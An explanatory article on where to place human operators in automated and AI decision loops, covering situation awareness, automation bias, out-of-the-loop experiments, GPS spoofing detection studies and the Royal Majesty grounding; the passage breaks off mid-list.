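# Placing Human Operators in AI Decision Loops: Judging Information and Retaking Control

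## What people in an AI decision loop are asked to do

A decision loop is the repeating cycle in which a system takes in data, interprets it, chooses an action and acts. Software runs such loops in aircraft, cars, hospitals and offices, and a growing share of that software is AI. These systems can go wrong when someone feeds them false data, when conditions drift away from those their makers tested, or when a part fails. Organisations usually keep people nearby to catch these problems, and the law sometimes requires it. People in aviation and process control have long asked where to place these operators in the loop, what they need to see and how they should train. Some of the fullest records come from conventional automation, so several of the most instructive cases for AI oversight involve no AI.

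### Five places to stand around a drone

Take a small drone on a delivery flight. A satellite receiver gives its position, software plans a route from that position to the destination, and an autopilot turns the route into motor commands. The drone moves, the receiver gives a new position, and the cycle starts again. A person could stand at any of five points:

- At the data, comparing the reported position with the camera picture or a known landmark before the software plans with it.
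- At the recommendation, reading the proposed route and looking for faults, such as a leg that crosses a school playground.
- At the action, where the drone stays on the ground until the person approves the flight.
- Beside the loop, watching the flight on a screen with the power to stop it.
- In reserve, doing other work until an alarm calls for help.

One aircraft can combine several of these tasks. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for an open-source drone autopilot, gives a conventional example. When a drone carries two satellite receivers, PX4 compares them and reports a disagreement of more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically. In flight, the disagreement must last two seconds to be reported. By default, PX4 only warns the user, who has to decide how to respond. For most other faults, the drone first hovers or circles for a set number of seconds, which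 gives the user time to notice and override before it flies home or lands. To override, the user has to switch flight modes, because moving the control sticks during the pause has no effect. The user can also use a kill switch, which stops every motor at once and lets the drone fall.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves or chooses the action. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow what the system is doing, or have no time or means to intervene. For example, someone who approves a drone's take-off is in the loop, and someone who watches the flight with a hand near the mode switch is on the loop. A backup operator who is answering email when the alarm sounds is out of the loop for at least the first few seconds,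 even if their job is to monitor the flight.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in debates on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for further training. A single operator may now have to do all three.

Sources still use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates the two positions by their causal role. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains that, in this taxonomy, a person in the loop is a necessary part of producing the output, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. On this view, oversight proper belongs on the loop, because checking a system takes judgment that is at least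 partly independent of it. A clerk who approves every item as a routine step is just another component of the system. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, applies "on the loop" to operations so fast that nobody expects a person to step in before an error occurs. The person can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. By the definitions above, that person is out of the loop for the first error.

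Each position also has its own weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest, and warns that people start rubber-stamping decisions when volume rises. On-the-loop control keeps the system fast but relies on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. The same work adds a position "over the loop", where people set objectives and review aggregate results. This scales well but reveals harm to an individual late.

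### Four functions a designer can automate separately

A person's position in the loop does not show how much of the analysis and decision-making the machine has already done. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The drone's receiver gathers information, its navigation software analyses it, its route planner chooses an action and its autopilot carries it out, but a person could do any of these instead.

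Suppose two companies both require a human to approve each flight. One shows the approver the camera picture, the map and both receiver readings. The other shows only a green light marked "route safe". Both approvers are in the loop, but the second has nothing to check the green light against. Designers need to find out by experiment how far they can automate analysis and choice before people lose the ability to catch errors.

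The split also shows how an error in one stage affects later ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the control loop more coarsely into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and lists ways each can fail. Sensing can be distorted or late, decision-making can be rigid or corrupted, and an intervention can come at the wrong moment. A sensing error affects every later stage. If the drone's reported position is wrong, the planner may produce a good route from the wrong starting point, and a reviewer who sees only the route will find nothing wrong with it.

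### Three tasks that share the name "oversight"

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. It distinguishes handover, where a human takes over when the system reaches the limits of its competence, from error detection, where a human spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Dividing the work into three tasks helps in deciding where to put an operator, because a person well placed for one task can be useless for another.

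One task is judging whether information is reliable. This requires independent evidence, meaning evidence that reaches the person by a route the suspected fault or attack has not affected. The drone's second receiver provides such evidence if the first receiver is broken, but not if a false satellite signal reaches both antennas, because both receivers would then give the same wrong position. A camera image of a river that should not be there would be independent evidence in that case. The time available for this judgment varies. A pilot may have seconds to doubt a reading, while the slow decline of a diagnostic model may show only in totals gathered over weeks. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe a separate layer of "systemic" oversight, in which developers watch for trends that no front-line user could see in a single case.

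Another task is to steer the system back within safe limits, the conditions in which it is known to avoid harm, such as a block of airspace, a minimum height or a maximum speed. The person needs to know where the limit is, how fast the system is approaching it and which correction will work, but doesn't need to find the cause first. A drone heading for an airport should turn round whether the trouble is wind, a bad map or sabotage. The time is often short, which makes this the easiest of the three tasks to hand to a simple automatic device. But the basic boundary in PX4 triggers its response only after the drone has crossed it, and the manual advises operators who must not cross a line to set a second boundary further in, with enough room between the two to stop or turn.

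Takeover, the transfer of full control from the system to a person, is the most demanding task. The person must know the machine's present state, have working controls and be skilled enough to use them, when something has already gone wrong. There must also be a safe fallback state, which is the condition a system enters when neither it nor a person can continue safely. For a car, this may be a stop at the roadside, and for a small drone, a landing on open ground. An airliner at cruising height has no fallback state close at hand, so a person or an automated system has to keep flying it.

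Human operators need both the information to judge an AI system and the means to intervene. A reviewer who rightly doubts the drone's position but has no access to the mode switch can only raise the alarm. A pilot who has a kill switch but no independent evidence cannot tell when to press it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

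### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

Situation awareness is what an overseer has to know at a given moment. The National Academies use the definition of the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. A drone operator who reads two different positions from two receivers has reached level 1. The operator reaches level 2 by realising that at least one receiver must be wrong and that the route depends on the position, and level 3 by working out that the drone will cross the airport boundary in about twenty seconds. People can fail at any level, and a display of accurate numbers ensures only level 1.

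Asking people afterwards how much they understood is a poor test because they forget, generalise, and reconstruct events to fit the outcome. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers instead freeze a simulation and ask participants about the situation at that instant. They do this at random moments so that participants can't prepare for the questions, and they can then compare the answers with what was true in the simulation. In one air traffic simulation, experienced controllers who answered such questions reported a smaller share of the aircraft as traffic grew heavier.

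Freezing works only where the action can stop, and it partly tests memory because the screen goes blank. A study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, compared it with three alternatives while air traffic control instructors handled simulated traffic: a self-rating, questions that did not rely on memory, and a count of the errors built into the scenarios that the instructors detected.

The concept of situation awareness is also disputed. Critics say investigators reason in a circle when they infer from a bad decision that the operator had lost awareness, then use that loss to explain the decision. The National Academies point to a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which measured awareness predicted performance. Critics have objected to meta-analysis in this field that includes only positive and statistically significant correlations, because that guarantees a positive result. The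 measure is easiest to defend when researchers take it before the outcome is known. In an accident report, "lost situation awareness" explains little until the investigator identifies what the crew failed to perceive, understand or foresee.

### Automation bias

People can have all the evidence on the screen and still not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. This bias leads people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which participants made decisions using a model's score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, because they anchored on it and so repeated the model's error.

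If a route planner has been right two hundred times, checking the next route as if it came from a stranger takes effort and will probably find nothing, so it would be wrong to put skipping the check down to laziness. Employers may add to the pressure, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the system more or less depending on how reliable it is in the case at hand. A long good record is weak evidence about a flight on which the receivers disagree. General advice to be sceptical does not help much, since a person who doubts everything equally will override good outputs along with bad ones.

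### Bainbridge's ironies

When an automated system runs smoothly for long periods, its operators also lose the skills they need when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave them the hard tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators then get no practice at those tasks.

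Manual skills are the first to fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a novice when taking over. Worse, such an operator cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

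Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this. A person monitoring an automated process who is called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

Human monitoring is also unreliable over long periods. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can even hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge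 wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues from scattered studies and does not claim that automation always harms the operator. It cites simulator work in which an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit, and other work in which pilots facing an emergency planned further ahead because the autopilot had freed them from steering. Nearly forty years later, the National Academies concluded that people still often struggle to oversee automation, and blamed both poor vigilance and designs that leave them disengaged. They recommended practice in simulated scenarios with edge cases and novel events. Bainbridge had already proposed regular hands-on control or simulator time, and had noted the irony that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

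### The time condition

All of this takes time, and the time is limited. The time budget is the interval between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervention prevents harm. A person can serve as a safeguard only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time budget.

An invented example shows how little time an operator may have. The drone is flying at 12 metres per second towards an airport boundary 300 metres away when its two receivers begin to give conflicting readings. If it can brake at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate), so braking must start within 276 metres, or 23 seconds. The warning appears after 2 seconds, and the operator looks up 5 seconds later. Comparing the camera picture with the map takes another 12 seconds, and switching modes takes 3. Braking therefore starts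 after 22 seconds, and the drone stops 12 metres short of the boundary. An operator with the same screen and authority who needed 15 seconds to understand the picture would have been too late.

Better alarms help a person notice a problem sooner, independent evidence already on the screen helps them understand it sooner, and practice helps them act sooner. A designer can also give the person more time, as PX4 does by making the drone hover before it does anything drastic, although hovering in place depends on a sound position estimate. Bainbridge also described the limits in terms of time. If a process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If there is somewhat less time, responses practiced on a realistic simulator may gain the person a little more. Failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic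 response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant.

Whether a person could have met the condition in a real case depends on the answers to four questions:

- What could the person see that the machine could not, and did that evidence come by an independent route?
- How much time was there between the first sign of trouble and the last useful moment, and how much of it went on noticing, understanding and acting?
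- What state counted as safe, and could the system or the person still reach it?
- How had the person prepared, and had that preparation included the failure that came?

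## Laboratory experiments on how much of the loop to automate

An operator who takes over from a machine spends part of the available time working out what is going on. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists and engineers have tested whether people handle this worse when the machine had been doing more of the work. Typically, they give people a simulated task, vary how much of it the software does, and then make the software fail. They call the resulting slow or clumsy takeover the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

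### A navigation aid that stops working

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, ran one of the best-known of these experiments. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists. The experiment compared five levels of control:

- Manual: the participant decides alone.
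- Decision support: the system recommends and the participant decides.
- Consensual: the system chooses, and acts once the participant agrees.
- Monitored: the system chooses and acts unless the participant vetoes it.
- Full automation: the system decides and acts without the participant.

When the expert system failed, participants had to decide unaided, and they took longer after full automation than after manual work. Low awareness was associated with slow decisions. Intermediate levels of control reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

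Participants' level 2 awareness, their understanding of what the data meant, declined, but their level 1 awareness, their perception of the data, did not. They were evidently still watching the screen, so inattention is a poor explanation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the decline mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the options, but when they watch a program choose, they can read the same figures without relating them. An employer who checks only that an overseer opened every screen would not detect this loss of understanding.

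Participants were less aware at the consensual level, which is close to what many organisations mean by human approval of an AI system's decisions, than in manual work. But nobody could crash, so the experiment can't show whether the extra decision time would have exceeded the time available in a real situation.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people performed the task at various levels of automation. Automating the last step helped most when the system was working normally, but people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered worse when it failed. Situation awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, which seems to contradict the navigation experiment. The results may differ because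 automation frees attention, which people can use to understand the situation or for something else.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that software did more of a given function, or took over later functions in the sequence from gathering information to acting. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

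| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. The correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so a designer cannot use them to work out how many seconds a more automated system will add to a takeover. Individual results also vary, with awareness falling in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, staying level in four and rising in two.

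The trade-off was steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. On a drone, this boundary separates software that reports "the two receivers disagree" from software that decides to land. Onnasch and her co-authors suggested that choosing actions helps people maintain their understanding, much as people remember words better when they have produced them themselves.

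The −0.90 is less solid than it looks because only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own group. The pooled results also did not support the older advice that a medium level of automation is best, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk when operators had to take over.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that these findings apply to professionals doing realistic work. In their experiment, eight licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator followed operating procedures with a computerised aid, which ran in a manual condition and at three higher degrees of automation.

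Skraaning and Jamieson described the scenario in a 2024 rejoinder to their critics. A crew first spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open. A disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, then triggered the relief system again, and an automatic reactor shutdown later did the same. Each time, the crew had to close a separate block valve quickly, because the stuck relief valve could cause a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.

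Automation had no reliable effect on how the crews dealt with the valve or on their workload. Their awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect, because the valve failed and the aid did not. A crew with a more automated aid had more working help in managing a plant fault. A test of the effect would require the aid itself to disappear or recommend a wrong step. The two kinds of failure overlap somewhat, since the stuck valve also kept the automated procedure from moving to its next step. But it is easier to notice that an aid has stopped than that it is continuing with a wrong answer.

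The two sides also disagreed about the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators kept working with the relevant readings. They added that freezing the simulator to ask questions might have disrupted the work. The questionnaire is still weak evidence of what a crew understood in the first minute of the fault, when a takeover would begin.

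Eight crews is a small sample for claiming that an effect is absent, so Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). But operators reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased, according to the pair's 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Jamieson and Skraaning later warned that this could reflect unfamiliarity with the new aid or a dislike of it.

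Other nuclear experiments have not settled the matter. In another simulator, Jamieson and Skraaning found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming awareness or the response to failures, but most participants were engineers who worked alone. Qing Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that high automation came with good performance and lower workload, but also lower awareness.

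The stuck-valve results are decent evidence that a trained crew with a sound aid can manage a fault in the plant, but much weaker evidence about an aid that misleads its user. Researchers have also tested a misleading aid, a computerised procedure that wrongly put a green tick beside a step whose condition the plant had not met. Unlicensed operators at a training centre did not notice the error, but a crew whose work rules required them to check everything caught it in a plant's training simulator.

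### What a more transparent display adds

A transparent display shows what the automation is sensing, what it is doing and what it will do next. The National Academies want research on AI displays to also cover the validity of the underlying data and the system's confidence. Such a display is meant to preserve operators' understanding even when the software performs most of the task.

A flight simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two ways of presenting an aid's output. Twenty-seven airline pilots, in three groups of nine, flew 20 approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that gave instructions for responding. Both displays helped when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with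 the command display. This matches the boundary in the pooled experiments, here with professional pilots and an aid that was itself in error.

But the status display only reduced the harm. It drew on the same faulty information as the aid, so it gave the pilots no independent evidence that the aid was wrong. An AI system that explains its reasoning has the same weakness, because a clear explanation of a plan based on false data can make the plan more convincing.

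Onnasch and her co-authors found no sign that better displays reduced the losses after a breakdown, but they had too few experiments to rule out an effect. Skraaning and Jamieson, who have run transparency experiments with plant operators, think the field is more enthusiastic about transparency than the evidence justifies and that researchers often don't define the term clearly.

### From fixed rules to learned models

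Nearly all this evidence concerns software that follows fixed rules. This includes a recent study by Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), which tested a computer-based nuclear emergency procedure at two levels of automation. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, which offers a theoretical framework but no experiment, Schrills and Franke (2026) argue that the problems of older automation carry over to AI and get worse. A heating system run by a neural network leaves its user unsure when the heat will come on, as older controllers did, but its workings are harder to inspect.

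In the older experiments, automating the analysis did less harm than automating the choice. But a learned model may condense thousands of signals into one judgement that nobody can retrace. A person who keeps the final choice but receives only that judgement may have little information to reason from. Experiments should test whether that person loses understanding at an earlier stage of automation than the 2014 results suggest.

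### Which functions the person should keep

The experiments suggest that a person who may have to take over should keep at least part of the choice of action and some of the work of carrying it out. Automating the gathering and analysis of information interferes less with the takeover. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports this, reporting faster responses on a monitoring task when the pilot kept the final decision than under full automation.

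Pressing "approve" is a poor substitute for choosing, given the results at the consensual level of the navigation experiment. A drone operator could instead pick between two or three routes with the map and camera picture in view, or mark a preferred route before seeing the software's. Either would take longer than approving and sometimes produce a worse route. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a slow takeover would do. There is much less reason to keep operators practised at choosing where a reliable automatic fallback exists and nobody expects them to take control.

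These recommendations rest on limited evidence. Fourteen of the 18 pooled experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. Students lack the habits that may have protected the nuclear crews, so the measured losses could be larger than those professionals would suffer. The short sessions probably bias the results in the other direction, because an afternoon is too brief for skills to fade as Bainbridge described, or for someone to build up the trust that comes from months without a fault. The experiments therefore support the direction of the effect better than any estimate of its size in a working control room.

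The failures in these experiments are also unlike many real ones. Skraaning and Jamieson quote the psychologist Shayne Loft, who observed that participants usually face a fixed quota of randomly timed failures. They can learn only how often the automation fails, whereas experienced operators learn the conditions in which it tends to fail. Skraaning and Jamieson also cite Kanaan and Donmez's review of research on automated driving, which found that most studies used hidden mode changes or sudden handovers to the driver. Only two used a systemic failure, such as automation that keeps running in conditions its designers never planned for.

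## Drone operators and pilots checking a false satellite position

In most of the laboratory experiments, the automation failed while the data on the screen stayed correct. In GPS spoofing, the software works as intended but on false data. A satellite receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals. A spoofing attacker transmits counterfeit signals, which make the receiver calculate a position that is wrong but looks normal. Jamming blocks the signals instead, and the receiver usually shows that it has lost its position.

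A person who sees only the map can't detect a false satellite position any better than the machine can, because the map shows the position the receiver reports. The autopilot steers to keep that reported position on the planned route, so the icon follows the route while the real drone flies somewhere else. The person needs both a reason to check the position and independent evidence to check it against, such as a camera picture, a radio beacon on the ground or the depth of water under a ship.

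### Matching the camera to the map

*Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, Duke University, 2019) reports a study of whether drone operators could make this check. Thirty-six people supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. They steered the drones around hazard areas and counted road junctions in the camera image at each target. Occasionally a simulated attack turned a drone 30 to 60 degrees off course, and an alert followed 10 to 20 seconds later. Each person received 15 alerts over the two sessions, eight real and seven false.

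To check an alert, the participant compared the drone's live camera picture with its position on the map. If the camera showed a coastline where the map showed a street grid, the drone was under attack. A participant who concluded this could override the drone and send it home.

Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alerts. They missed the other 22% of attacks, leaving the attacked drone alone, and raised false alarms on the other 16% of false alerts, judging a sound drone to be under attack. These are good results for people who had practised for 18 minutes and had no special training in detecting attacks, but 12 participants lost at least one drone through a wrong judgement. The team reported this as 17%, which matches 12 of the 72 sessions, but 12 of the 36 participants is a third.

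Participants who took longer over their decisions were right less often (a correlation of −0.375). Difficult comparisons probably take longer and also produce more mistakes, so this doesn't show that hurrying helps. Supervising six drones instead of three didn't measurably reduce detection, but average damage from hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4 on the simulator's scale, so the heavier load did affect performance in a different task. Zhu and her co-authors also identified two main checking strategies from the participants' actions and found no significant difference in correct detection between them.

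Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real operators. An alert always prompted the check, so the experiment measured how well people judge a suspect drone but not whether they would have suspected it themselves. The researchers also assumed that the video was genuine. An attacker who could fake both the video and the position might make them match, so that comparing them would not reveal the attack.

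### What a verdict is worth when attacks are rare

More than half of the alerts in the experiment were real. An operator of delivery drones might see a hundred alerts from faulty equipment for every real attack, and the same skill would then produce much less reliable verdicts. Let *r* be the share of alerts that are real, *h* the share of real attacks that operators recognise and *f* the share of false alerts that they mistake for attacks. The share of "attacked" verdicts that are correct is

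*r* × *h* ÷ (*r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

With *h* at 0.78 and *f* at 0.16, as in the experiment, the results are:

| | 8 real alerts in 15 | 1 real alert in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that operators call attacks | 6.24 | 0.78 |
| False alerts that operators call attacks | 1.12 | 15.84 |
| "Attacked" verdicts that are right | 85% | 5% |
| "Not attacked" verdicts that are right | 77% | 99.7% |

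In the second case, an operator who acts on every "attacked" verdict recalls about 16 unattacked drones per hundred alerts and will usually catch the one attacked drone. Those unnecessary recalls may be acceptable if they only delay parcels, but not if they interrupt a search for a missing person. The 99.7% is only slightly better than the 99% that someone would achieve by always answering "not attacked" without checking. The calculation assumes that operators would judge as well when attacks were rare, which the experiment did not test. The same calculation applies to clinicians judging AI output when a disease is rare.

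A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Each independent "attacked" verdict multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.78 ÷ 0.16, or about 4.9. If one alert in 100 is real, two verdicts raise the probability of an attack to 19% and three raise it to 54%. But an operator who looks again at the same road junction will probably repeat any mistake. A ground radar track, or the verdict of a colleague who has not heard the first one, would add more evidence than a second look.

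The operator can also use what is known about spoofing in the area. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for spoofing in the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They searched for motion that no ship could make, such as travel over land or at more than 60 knots. They then looked for places where many ships showed such motion at once, because regional spoofing displaces many ships while a faulty transmitter affects one. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

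One hotspot was in the Red Sea near Sudan, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. The accident was attributed to spoofing, and the ship's reported track had diverged from its true track before the grounding. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of interference at the same location in data from January 2025. A crew with a map of such hotspots would have had reason to take a small disagreement between instruments seriously. If half the alerts in an area are real, an operator as accurate as those at Duke is right 83% of the time when reporting an attack.

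### Choosing when to ask for a check

An operator can't compare the camera with the map all day, and a slow attack may never trigger an alert. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues therefore compute, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, when the system should ask for a check and which route the drone should fly until then. They treat the problem as a stochastic game in which the drone and its operator take turns against the attacker, and chance decides some of the outcomes, including whether the operator's check succeeds.

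The drone moves across a 10-by-10 grid, one square at a time, in any of eight compass directions. The attacker can leave each move unchanged or shift it to a neighbouring direction, because automatic detectors could catch a larger change. The model tracks both the drone's apparent position and its true position. If the drone tries to move north six times and the attacker shifts every move to the north-east, its true position ends up six squares east of its apparent one.

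The probability of a successful check depends on how similar the two places look. An operator can easily tell a harbour from a suburb, but not one suburb from the next. To estimate this probability, the researchers asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of locations and trained a model to predict the ratings. Earlier, the 36 drone operators had relied mostly on road patterns and made fewer errors with them (15%) than with terrain (20%) or landmarks (19%).

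An ordinary version of this game would produce a useless plan, because the drone's best move would depend on its true position, which it does not know. Elfar and his co-authors solve this by delaying the attacker's moves:

1. The drone commits to a series of moves, followed by a check.
2. The software works through the ways in which the attacker could have bent those moves.
3. If the check succeeds, the drone corrects its position and a new round starts from there.
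4. If the check fails, the drone learns nothing about the attacker's moves and must fly on or ask again.

The software searches for the route and the moment to check that give the best chance of reaching a checkpoint with a successful check and without entering a hazard area, under the worst attack the model allows.

In the test mission, the longer the drone waited to check, the less reliable a check the software could guarantee, probably because the attacker had more time to steer the drone to a place that resembled the expected one. Checking after the sixth move kept the detour short and was nearly as reliable as checking after the seventh or eighth. If the drone waited more than nine moves, the software could no longer guarantee that the drone would avoid the hazards. The software could guarantee some chance of reaching the target against the worst attack only if the mission included more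 than four checks.

This asks the operator a limited number of well-timed questions instead of telling them to stay alert, which people are bad at doing. It also moves some of the work to the route planner, which can send the drone over a distinctive junction just before asking for help. But the model leaves out the operator's skill and workload, and assumes that repeating a check does not change its chance of success. In the mission, the attacker also could not act before the first check. Nobody flew the planned missions with human operators. In a small picture test, one group found the places the drone might reach on the safer route easier to tell apart from the target. Another group, which felt rushed, showed no clear preference.

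### Student pilots with no warning

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested what people do when no alert points to the fault. Thirty student pilots, from beginners to holders of commercial licences, flew a simulated light aircraft through three scenarios:

- On a flight from Naples to Fort Myers in Florida, false distances, times and headings led towards the wrong airport.
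- On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, a false heading led towards the parallel runway and the main display showed too high a speed.
- Soon after take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed fell to zero.

The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, with beginners averaging 52 seconds and the most advanced group 42. The last leg of the Tampa approach would have taken two and a quarter minutes without the false data, so an average response would have used about a third of that time. The ten-second gap between groups is best treated as describing only these students, because the paper's significance test is hard to interpret. Its cut-off value of 7.71 does not fit a comparison of three groups and 30 people.

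Students who responded faster did not necessarily diagnose the problem correctly. All the students appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The advanced pilots handled the situations better and were more likely to radio for help, but students at every level looked for evidence that confirmed their first explanation. On average, students spent 71% of their measured viewing time on the main flight display and a few related figures, where the false data appeared. Students who reported more awareness of GPS risks also reported more confidence in GPS.

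The students' mistake was more reasonable than the scoring suggests. Two of the scenarios falsified the indicated airspeed, which a real light aircraft measures from air pressure, not satellites. A pilot whose indicated airspeed suddenly drops to zero should suspect a faulty sensor, which airline crews have faced in real flights. In the Naples scenario, the moving map kept showing the true position because the simulator could not falsify it. Students could therefore detect the deception by comparing the two displays, but in a real attack the map would probably be wrong too.

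Durieux and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out air traffic control and all backup systems, timed eye movements with a stopwatch, and relied on one analyst to code signs of bias. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often pilots would fall for spoofing. It better supports the recommendation that pilots practise identifying which instruments share a source, because a pilot who knows this can find a trustworthy reading without first working out who or what corrupted the others.

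### The *Royal Majesty* and a check that could not fail

The same problem can arise without an attacker. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) gives an unusually full record of people relying on a position that had become inaccurate without their noticing.

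About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, its GPS antenna cable came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using compass heading and speed. It did not correct for the wind and current pushing the ship west. The unit chirped for one second and then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. Nobody had connected an external alarm, although the unit had a switch for one.

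The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position and warned the crew if this differed from the GPS unit's position by more than a set distance, which was 200 metres that day. Once the GPS unit was also dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the ship's own heading and speed, so they agreed even as both drifted away from the ship's true position. The GPS unit marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had expected the unit to signal a fault in a different way and had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark.

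The ship sailed like this for more than 33 hours. Loran-C, a second system that used radio stations on land, was working on the same bridge, but the autopilot could use only one source at a time and did not compare the two. The officers plotted their hourly positions from GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the master found just after the grounding.

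In the last four hours the crew had several chances to notice the error:

- At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not confirm it by eye because of glare, and it was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away.
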